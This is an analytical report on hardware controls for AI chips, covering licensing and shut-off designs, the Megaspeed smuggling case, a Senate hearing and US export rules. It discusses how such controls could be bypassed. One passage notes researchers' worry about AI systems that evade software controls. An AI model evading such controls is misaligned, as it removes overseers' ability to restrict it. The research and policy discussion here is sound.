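Researchers usually call the licence scheme offline licensing, because the chip doesn't need a permanent connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a version in which each licence is a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used up that amount, the operator has to get another licence.

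In the earlier example of a training run on 29,000 H100s over 100 days, each chip does about 3.4 × 10^21 operations. If a licence covers a week's work, or 2.4 × 10^20 operations, each chip needs 15 licences to finish. A regulator could halt the run by refusing any of the 14 renewals, for example if the laboratory had not tested the model for dangerous abilities. A location check would not let a regulator do this. However, a simple licence would apply to a chatbot company's chips in the same way, because it counts operations whatever their purpose.

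### A gift to hackers?

Reber's main security argument is that a built-in control is a single point of failure. If one key can disable every chip, anyone who steals it can shut them all down. He mentions GPUs in CT scanners and air-traffic radar, though CSIS notes that the draft bill covered data-centre chips and excluded consumer hardware and devices outside data centres. A stolen key would not affect a scanner with its own small GPU, but it might affect a hospital that sends its scans to a cloud service.

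In 2022 hackers stole such keys from Nvidia itself, taking two code-signing certificates that others then used to disguise malware as Nvidia software. That risk makes Reber's argument very strong against a secret backdoor, because owners can't guard against something they don't know about. The argument is nearly as strong against a disclosed shut-off, which would expose honest owners to attack, while a smuggler could avoid it by disconnecting the chip from the network.

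Nvidia's chips already have a weak point of this kind, since they accept firmware that carries the company's signature. But customers choose when to install new firmware, so the first victims of a malicious version could warn the others. A shut-off command would leave no time for such a warning, because it would reach every connected chip at once.

Renewable licences are harder to judge. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each controlling some essential piece of circuitry. A block works as follows:

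1. It starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its piece of the circuit and the chip produces faulty results.

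Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would take fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker who could safely bypass each block 99.9% of the time would still fail on about ten, which could be enough to spoil the chip's calculations.

So the licensing authority is a single point of failure, though the chip is not. Anyone who steals the authority's key can issue unlimited licences, which defeats the control but leaves the chips running. If someone destroys every copy of the key, the chips stop permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to sign together, using different keys for different batches of chips, and making licences last for days to allow time to repair a broken connection.

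These precautions reduce the danger but don't remove it. The allowance returns to zero at power-on, so a data centre that lost both its electricity and its connection couldn't restart until someone brought it new licences. The authority would also have to issue about 23,000 licences a second for a million chips if, as Petrie assumes, each chip has 1,000 blocks and each block needs two licences a day.

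The argument about a single point of failure is weakest against a chip that only reports on itself, because there is no stop command to steal. The reporting software could still have flaws, and CSIS notes critics' concern that any chip that contacts a server gives attackers another way in. But these concerns apply equally to the monitoring software that Nvidia offers its customers.

### Can Nvidia repair a faulty control?

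Reber calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". A company can quickly replace bad software, but it can't rewire millions of chips that customers have already installed.

Reber mentions Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018. The industry reduced the danger with software updates, some of which slowed computers down, but complete fixes required new processors. These examples support his point about how serious hardware flaws can be, although they also show that software can sometimes limit the harm.

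Petrie's design has the problem that Reber describes. The chip checks licences against a public key wired into its circuits so that nobody can replace the key after manufacture. If a thief got the matching secret key, nobody could switch those chips to a new key. Petrie would include several kinds of block in each chip, some with different cryptography, so that breaking one method wouldn't unlock everything.

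A control in firmware would be much easier to repair. According to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), existing chips could support offline licensing within a year if they had three common security features:

- a check that firmware is genuine
- protection against reinstalling an older version
- secure memory that keeps its contents without power

Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three, though other researchers doubt that its protection against older firmware is strong enough. Petrie also warns that firmware controls could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks.

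Whatever makes a control hard for a smuggler to remove also makes it hard for Nvidia to repair. Reber is right that anything hardwired, including the strongest licence designs, is permanent, but this argument has little force against firmware licences or reports that need only a software update.

### The Clipper chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993 for encrypting phone calls. Two government agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key in escrow so that investigators with legal authority could listen to calls. Companies and privacy advocates objected, and the government eventually dropped the plan.

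According to NVIDIA's post, researchers found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system. The best-known flaw mainly threatened the government's access. Each encrypted call carried a block of data that investigators needed to recover the key, and only a 16-bit checksum protected that block. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user would need at most about 65,000 attempts to find a fake block that passed the check. The user would then have strong encryption that the government couldn't open. Determined owners of AI chips may likewise get around a control that still burdens everyone else.

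The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* answers Reber's slogan. The Center, an American nonprofit that Hendrycks runs, supports the bill and lists three real differences between Clipper and a location check. A location check needs no new hardware, it can't read the user's data, and companies would run it openly, whereas Clipper used a secret algorithm.

The Clipper comparison doesn't work well against a simple shut-off or licence either, because neither requires anyone to read a customer's data. CSIS makes a better case by focusing on commercial damage. Foreign companies used Clipper to sell their own products as more private, and they could do the same if American chips carried government controls.

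### Find my phone

People who support controls on chips sometimes compare these controls to the features that let you locate or erase a lost phone. Reber replies that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

The difference is real, because a phone's owner turns the feature on to protect the phone from a thief, whereas an export control protects other people from what the chip's owner might do. But this difference also means that an optional feature can't enforce an export control, since a smuggler who owns the chips will leave it off.

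The Center for AI Safety quotes this sentence to defend location checks but leaves out the word "optional". With the word restored, the quotation could support a licence for which the chip's owner holds the key, but not a legal mandate. Petrie and colleagues would allow different parties to set a chip's rules, from its owner to a group of governments. A cloud company that held the keys to its own chips could disable stolen ones, much as a phone's owner can disable a stolen phone.

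Reber also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Some American car lenders do fit devices that stop the engine from starting if a borrower misses payments. The borrower usually agrees to this in the loan contract, so it isn't a backdoor, but few people would choose it if they could get an ordinary loan. The consent argument therefore rules out secret backdoors. How strongly it counts against other designs depends on whether customers can refuse them and still buy good chips elsewhere.

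### What happened to trust in the H20?

Reber's last argument is that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". A week after the post, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

This is some evidence for Reber, because American proposals alone had given the regulator a reason to act. But the Chinese government already wanted companies to buy domestic chips, and Geopolitechs adds that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose after American officials publicly said it wasn't advanced. It's impossible to tell how much of the damage came from fear of a shut-off.

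CSIS offers a better example from outside China. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because of cost and partly because of concerns about American control through its software. But a company that wants the best AI chips has fewer alternatives than an air force, which can buy a French or other European fighter instead.

Only the argument about trust applies to all four designs, and it matters much more for a shut-off or a licence than for a report. A foreign bank may dislike telling Nvidia where its chips are, but it has far more to fear if an American official can stop the chips from working during a trade dispute.

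### What have engineers built?

Proposals for controls on chips became much more detailed in 2024. The research organisation RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*. struct (2024), a technical blog, compared both to the digital locks that film and game companies use to prevent copying.

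According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), RAND's version of offline licensing would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. RAND also described a "fixed set", a group of chips that exchange data quickly with each other but slowly with chips outside the group. If each group had 256 chips, a laboratory would struggle to join 29,000 of them for one training run. But developers are getting better at training over slow connections, and some start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over the internet.

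CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that full on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. Even if chipmakers had started in January 2024, the controls would have become widespread only between mid-2029 and early 2032. As an incentive, CNAS (2024) proposed in December 2024 that the government exempt chips with approved security features from new export restrictions.

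Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which could monitor all data going in and out. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

The guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result of a training run, recording the computation used to produce it. A developer could add up the receipts to prove, without revealing the model, that its training had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Governments could also set rules, such as requiring a large run to stop unless the developer performs certain safety tests. The processor would come much closer to governing what customers train than any location check would.

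FlexHEG would also give its guarantee processor more access to customers' work than any other design, which makes it the proposal most like Clipper. Petrie and colleagues try to address this by making the design public and encrypting what leaves the device. They also admit that flexHEG couldn't judge intent. A model searching for security holes does the same computation whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them.

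In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose slowing a chip instead of stopping it. They agree with Reber that a full shutdown creates a single point of failure. They worry about both human misuse and AI systems that evade software controls. In a simulation of Nvidia's A100, they restricted the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Cutting its size to an eighth reduced the speed at which a model processes a prompt by up to 80% but barely affected how fast it generates an answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly did roughly the reverse, slowing answer generation much more than prompt processing.

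The slowdown took at most 80,000 clock cycles to settle, or less than a ten-thousandth of a second. An 80% cut makes a task take five times as long, which gives people time to investigate but doesn't prevent the task from finishing. Someone also has to detect the danger and send a signed command, which leaves open who would hold the signing key.

| Mechanism | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed firmware reports | In Nvidia's products |
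| Recognising training from power and network readings | 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
| Private safety tests, with the model hidden from the tester | Prototype on existing security hardware |
| Counting operations on the chip | The H100 has counters, but they were made for debugging and firmware can access them |
| Offline licensing | Intel sells a similar system for unlocking processor features; no working version for governing AI chips |
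| Fixed sets, embedded off-switches and flexHEG | Designs only |
| Throttling through the cache | Simulation only |

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and found that the ones closest to use mostly monitor chips or rely on ordinary administration, while those that would enforce rules inside the chip still need research. New designs also wouldn't change the chips already in use, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that these older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

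### Who would hold the keys?

Several researchers who favour hardware controls share Nvidia's fear of abuse. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative, even if engineers can make it work, because many states would refuse to give another government that much leverage over them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents offline licensing as a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could use to halt large AI projects, but they could also use it to halt a political opponent's project.

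One safeguard is to require several governments to approve a decision. If any three of five could renew a licence, no single government could shut down another country's data centres by withholding its signature. But three governments together could still do so, and an emergency stop would also need at least three to refuse.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest a "bill of rights" for chips, under which some work, such as small computing jobs or running approved models, would always be allowed, even without a licence. This would protect most hospitals and universities. But nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction later, so a loophole in the guaranteed rights might be permanent.

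A simpler option is to have chips prove facts and leave punishment to courts and regulators. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give states no new coercive power. Companies would still face more surveillance, but an official who wanted to stop a data centre would have to use the law rather than a key that disables its chips. This seems a much better starting point for a chipmaker's safety commitment than a kill switch, especially while the enforcement designs remain untested.

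### Did Nvidia contradict itself on location reports?

In his post, Reber objects to backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but praises monitoring software that customers use with their "knowledge and consent". He doesn't mention location checks, although BusinessWorld's headline describes Nvidia as urging America against them.

Nvidia has since made Fleet Intelligence mandatory for foreign AI cloud providers, as TechPowerUp reported in *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Fleet Intelligence is read-only software with public source code, so it is neither a kill switch nor a secret backdoor, although Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, describes the tracking as "hardware-level".

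Reber's defense of "optional" features under the user's control is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's policy, because Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for these companies. They still consent by signing a contract, but a company that refuses risks losing Nvidia as a supplier. Nvidia has therefore kept its promise about disabling chips but abandoned part of its case for voluntary tools. It would break that promise if it made a chip stop or slow down after a missed location check.

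## What did the Megaspeed affair show about leaving checks to the seller?

American investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore, helped move Nvidia's chips to China. Megaspeed denies this, and nobody had announced charges against it by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Even if a court eventually clears the company, the case is a useful test of a chipmaker's own checks. Nvidia looked into Megaspeed more than once and said it had found nothing missing, and reporters later compared Nvidia's answers with other records.

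### An unusual customer

Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company as a partner within four days, according to a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. By October 2025 it had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products through a Malaysian subsidiary, according to *Singapore police probe Nvidia customer Megaspeed over alleged China export violations*.

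There were several warning signs:

- Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming business, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reported. That matters because American rules since 2023 have also required a licence to sell advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the chips are going.
- It imported equipment worth many thousands of times its cash on hand and didn't explain where the money came from, according to Thairath Online.
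- American officials noticed that its imports didn't match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed.

Each of these could have an innocent explanation. A start-up can borrow against its chips or take payment from customers in advance, and it can store chips while a building is under construction. But a seller can check such explanations before it ships the chips. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so 17,500 chips need about 34 megawatts. A landlord or electricity company could confirm whether the buyer has arranged that much power.

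### What Nvidia checked

The official dates below come from a joint statement by the Department of Justice and the Commerce Department (Department of Justice, 2026). Most of the other dates come from *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

| Date | Event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation into Megaspeed | US government |
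| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | US government |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect the company and interview Alice Huang | US government |
| Mid-November 2025 | Nvidia says its inventory checks found everything where it should be | Nvidia, to Bloomberg |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million | Bloomberg, from Malaysian trade records |
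| December 2025 | Nvidia says it has checked more warehouses and that they held the missing hardware | Nvidia, to Bloomberg |
| November 2026 | Reporters trace Blackwell chips to a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang | Bloomberg |

The government was already suspicious of Megaspeed when Nvidia stopped selling to it, a month after investigators asked for records. The joint statement doesn't give Nvidia's reason. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, later told a White House official that the company had stopped because of bad publicity around Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call. Neither the timing nor Teter's reported explanation suggests that Nvidia's own checks had found a problem.

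Nvidia's ban also failed to keep new chips from reaching Megaspeed. Nvidia says the ban is still in force and that it has since sent only parts and replacements, with the Commerce Department's permission. But a server maker or reseller could have supplied Megaspeed without Nvidia breaking the ban, and some of the GB300s may have come from orders placed before June. If a GB300 is as fast as a B200, 17,544 of them could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 72 days.

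Nvidia's record of past sales also seems to have been incomplete. The company gave American officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, and Bloomberg found the count was 50,000 short. An inventory check depends on this count. If a customer has bought 130,000 chips but the seller's list contains only 80,000, an inspector could find every chip on the list and still miss the other 50,000, even if they were all in China. Nvidia may have used a better list for its own inspections, but it hasn't published one.

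Nvidia told the US government that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy. The two operators might have known Megaspeed by another name, or one side might be wrong. An independent inspector's report, with addresses and serial numbers, could have settled the question.

### The chips in Shanghai

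The most direct evidence of diversion concerns a small number of chips. Two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips at the Shanghai site, according to Free Malaysia Today. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* that one company, Shuoyao, pledged a rack of GB300s there as security for a $14 million loan. Bloomberg traced the rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "ordinary commercial cooperation".

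American law doesn't allow Blackwell sales to China, so somebody probably broke it to get the rack there. That doesn't prove Megaspeed was responsible, or that thousands of other chips took the same route. If the rack held the usual 72 chips, those were about 0.4% of the GB300s that Megaspeed imported in November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent its imports on to other countries, and that Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit.

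Reporters found much of this in trade and loan records, while Nvidia had its own sales data and could ask its server makers for theirs. In *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, Yang (2026) also used records to report on buyers that American law was supposed to exclude. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including affiliates it had learned about from recent news reports.

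### Did the government do better?

The Commerce Department identified Megaspeed early, but its investigation reportedly stalled. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that this happened after Teter became involved. According to Public Trust Tracker's more detailed account, which relies on unnamed officials, Teter emailed BIS staff in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The staff declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work at the request of the Justice Department, which was running a criminal investigation.

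So it isn't clear that Teter's email delayed anything. But if the account is right, Nvidia was contacting the officials investigating a customer that it was supposed to be checking itself. Nvidia had a legitimate reason to talk to them, since it held the sales records, but it also had an interest in the inquiry finding nothing.

The government's other failings are easier to establish. Singapore asked for American help in September 2025 and said it received little. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). In November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and that the answer was no. If that is true, officials share some of the blame. But the claim is odd, because Nvidia had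 supposedly banned Megaspeed five months before making it.

### The Senate hearing

Huang was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on export controls on 3 December 2026. He said that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

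The first was a change from what Huang had told reporters in Taiwan in May 2025, the same month investigators asked for the Megaspeed records. He had said then that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, and that the newest systems weighed nearly two tons, so nobody could slip one into a backpack.

The second claim is about what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if several customers were smugglers. A company that never investigated its customers could truthfully say the same. His similar statement about Megaspeed also doesn't show how thoroughly Nvidia had investigated.

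Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about smuggling and about having "counted" all of Megaspeed's chips (quoted in Decoding Fox News (2026), in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). She also said that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, including to Chinese military companies. The reported shortfall of 50,000 chips makes Huang's claim to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips hard to defend, but it doesn't prove that he lied. Huang told the committee that the supply chain is long and that chips leak out of it after Nvidia has sold them to computer makers.

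Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent computing power to customers who might have links to China's military. Huang replied that these users are "not my customers" and that knowing them is "a real problem for the world" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The Commerce Department's new rule on remote access addresses such rentals. Huang's answer is accurate, but Nvidia could have required Megaspeed to report on its large tenants when it approved the company as a cloud partner.

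Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, blamed Huang's mistakes on arrogance and called his support for selling older chips to China "totally unacceptable". Huang said he was taking steps to address the concerns, and argued that older American products should compete abroad if the government allows it. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, told Huang he didn't believe him and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors about what they knew.

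Ricketts asked about Jensen Huang's affair with Alice Huang, which was a conflict of interest. Jensen Huang said he had not volunteered it to the board and that the directors hadn't asked until recently. He denies giving her confidential information, and nobody has established that the relationship influenced a sale. But employees may hesitate to reject a customer whose founder is close to their chief executive, and a board can't assign the decision to someone else if it doesn't know about the conflict.

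A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Nvidia said the testimony had made its compliance clear. ABC News reported that lawmakers who had questioned Teter in private thought his account differed from Huang's. The committee expects to question Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on 17 December.

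### How common is chip smuggling?

According to the Department of Justice, American prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. They allege that the defendants smuggled billions of dollars' worth of chips. Three of the cases show what a seller's checks can and can't catch.

In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting chips, including 400 A100s that reached China, through Janford Realtor, a company that had never handled any property despite its name. A supplier that looked into the business could have found this out in an afternoon.

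A month later, prosecutors in Texas announced that a businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty. Hsu and his company had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors alleged that others in the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, Sandkyan. A seller wouldn't discover the relabeling by checking the buyer's paperwork, but it might by asking where the chips had gone.

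In the largest case, the one with the replica servers, prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of the scheme. Nvidia's direct customer was Supermicro, a large, well-known American manufacturer that would pass almost any background check, so Nvidia would have had to check Supermicro's customer to detect the alleged scheme.

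Singapore has also brought cases, charging three people with fraud in February 2025 (Lim, *Singapore charges three with fraud*, 2025). The servers in that investigation went to Malaysia, and a Singaporean minister said he didn't know whether they had stayed there, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). In November 2026 Singapore charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers. If each server held eight accelerators, a common number, the purchases would total about 7,300 chips.

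Prosecutions cover only the smugglers who get caught. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied on indirect evidence, such as reports about smuggling networks. In July 2025, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to find that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. That figure is a minimum because reporters can count only the deals they find. Neither estimate covers 2026.

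At $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost $4.2 billion, or less than 4% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the financial year ending January 2025. So Nvidia's checks could work for more than 96% of its sales and still let through a lot of computing power. If all 140,000 chips were H100s in one cluster, they could finish the run of 10^26 operations in three weeks. But smuggled chips are probably scattered among many owners, which makes such a run much harder.

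### What Nvidia changed

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee with three directors: Suzanne Nora Johnson (chair), Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. The committee will hire outside experts and meet at least once a quarter. Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams now report to the committee, and to the chief executive on daily business.

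Nvidia has also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and Huang told the Senate that the chief security officer would report directly to him. Press accounts differ on who supervises the compliance officer. Outlook India's *Nvidia Appoints Board-Level Chief Compliance Officer Amid US Export Control Scrutiny* (2026) says the officer reports to the board. Bonifacic's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that Nvidia originally intended the role to answer to a board committee. Both accounts could be right if the officer reports to Huang day to day and can also go to the board.

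The link to the board matters because an officer who answered only to Huang would find it difficult to investigate a customer Huang was close to, or to block a large sale he wanted. The outside experts could also help if the committee lets them inspect customers and see the sales records. But a committee that meets quarterly can't review individual orders. To prevent another four-day approval, it would have to set a rule, such as requiring someone to verify a new cloud company's owners, funding and building before it becomes a partner. Nvidia hasn't announced such a rule.

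All these changes concern where chips go and who gets them. The committee covers national security policy, export compliance and trade risk. Harvey Jones, who chairs the full board, mentioned the challenges that superintelligence poses for national security, but neither his statement nor Huang's testimony contains a proposal to ask what a buyer will train or how it will test the result.

The staff who already send customers questions before a sale could also ask about safety. But Nvidia struggled to establish how many chips Megaspeed had and where they were, which someone can check by visiting a building. It is harder to verify whether a developer tests its models properly, and Nvidia would have the same commercial reason to accept a reassuring answer. If Nvidia made a safety commitment about its customers, someone else would need to check at least some of the answers.

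## What does the law already require of those who supply computing power?

American export law requires chip suppliers to find out who will use their chips and, in some cases, what for. Since November 2026 the law has also covered chips that foreign data centres rent to Chinese companies. AI safety laws instead impose duties on the companies that develop models. People harmed by a supplier's customer can also sue the supplier, but they usually have to prove that the supplier knew a lot about what the customer was doing.

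### Chips that train military models

Most export controls depend on where the goods are going, but "catch-all" controls depend on what the buyer will do with them. They can therefore require a licence even for ordinary goods, such as a pump for a chemical-weapons plant. On 13 May 2025, BIS explained how these existing controls apply to chips that train AI models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists three activities that may need a licence:

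- sending advanced chips to a company, such as a foreign cloud provider, that will use them to train models for a customer based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China
- passing on chips that are already abroad, or changing their use, for the same purpose
- supporting such training in some other way, if the helper is American

The third could apply to Nvidia's engineers. They might need a licence to help a Malaysian cloud company with a training run for a Chinese customer, even if Nvidia had sold no chips for the run.

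A supplier needs a licence for these activities only if it has "knowledge" that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The requirement therefore applies only when the supplier knows both who the model is for and what that customer will do with it.

Export regulations define knowledge broadly, to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids the facts. The BIS statement also forbids exporters to "self-blind", so Nvidia couldn't escape the rule by telling its sales staff not to ask questions.

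Suppliers are supposed to look for warning signs. BIS's general list, which the statement refers to, includes these:

- The product doesn't fit the buyer's line of business.
- The buyer has little business background.
- The buyer offers cash for something expensive that companies usually finance.
- The buyer turns down routine installation or training.
- The delivery address belongs to a freight company.

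Janford Realtor, which did no property business despite its name, would have matched the first warning sign. A supplier can still make a sale that raises a warning sign, but it has to look into the sign. If it can't resolve its doubts, it should either stop the sale or ask BIS.

BIS also issued guidance specifically on AI chips that day. According to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a note from the law firm Wiley, suppliers should check whether a data centre can run at least 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, and review it more closely if it can. The reason, quoted in Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence*, is that such a site may have enough chips to train models for parties in countries of concern. At 140 kilowatts a rack, 10 megawatts can power about 5,100 Blackwell chips, which could finish a training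 run of 10^26 operations in about eight months. This is one of the few places in American law where a supplier must check a customer more closely because that customer could train a bigger model.

The May 2025 approach is weak because a supplier rarely knows what a model will be for. A Chinese developer might not know either, since the same language model can summarise contracts or intercepted messages. If the developer says it is building a chatbot and nothing suggests otherwise, the supplier needs no licence under the catch-all controls. However, Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* warns that the May 2025 statement puts cloud companies on notice about Chinese customers, which may allow BIS to treat them as having known about a violation.

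### The rule on remote access

For years, BIS didn't count renting out a computer as exporting it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), also from Wiley, traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore rent one in another country.

That changed on 19 November 2026, when an interim final rule took effect. The rule is "interim" because it took effect before the end of the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

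Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of compute to a company based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is based there. Unlike the May 2025 statement, the rule applies even if the supplier knows of no military purpose.

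"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates TPP the same way as the arithmetic score in its 2022 rule.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | about 5,070 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |

Fewer than five racks of B200s are enough to reach the limit, which is low by frontier standards. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations. But they could complete the 3 × 10^24 operations behind DeepSeek's V3 model in about four months, so the limit is low enough to affect serious developers as well as the very largest.

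Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains how the rule deals with some obvious workarounds. If a company links several data centres so that they work as one, BIS adds their compute together. If a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after it receives the chips, it needs a licence for the new use, even if it wasn't a party to the original sale. The rule also still covers chips that are built into a foreign-made server.

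A customer could perhaps still rent 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected cloud companies, giving it 3,000 chips without passing the limit at any one site. Training one large model this way would be awkward because the chips would have to exchange data over slow connections, but the arrangement could work well for running a finished model.

Data centres that already provided this much compute to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also notes that BIS makes contestable claims in the rule about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal.

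The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social network. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But an operator would have to make sure that a customer who rented 2,000 chips to recommend videos didn't also use them to train a language model.

The rule also now requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips for companies based in the United States are exempt if the shipments are reported. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the American companies must file monthly reports, whereas Morrison Foerster puts the duty on whoever exports or transfers the chips.

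The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal removed the export classification for model weights, which had been export law's main attempt to control finished models as well as hardware.

### One sale, step by step

Suppose a neocloud based in Singapore orders 80 racks of B200s, or 5,760 chips, for a new data centre in Johor, Malaysia. For simplicity, suppose Nvidia sells them directly.

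1. The B200 counts as an advanced chip, so the rules apply.
2. Malaysia is one of the five added countries and the buyer isn't American, so Nvidia needs a licence whoever the tenants are.
3. The racks will draw about 11 megawatts. Under the May 2025 guidance, Nvidia should therefore review the site more closely.
4. Nvidia asks about tenants. One is a start-up registered in Singapore, but its parent company is in Beijing, so it counts as Chinese.
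5. The start-up will rent 1,000 of the chips. Their combined TPP is 1,000 × 36,000 = 36 million, three times the limit.
6. It plans to train a language model, so it can't use the exemption for recommender systems.
7. Nvidia now knows all this, so it needs a licence under the remote-access part of the rule as well. BIS will judge the application on its merits.
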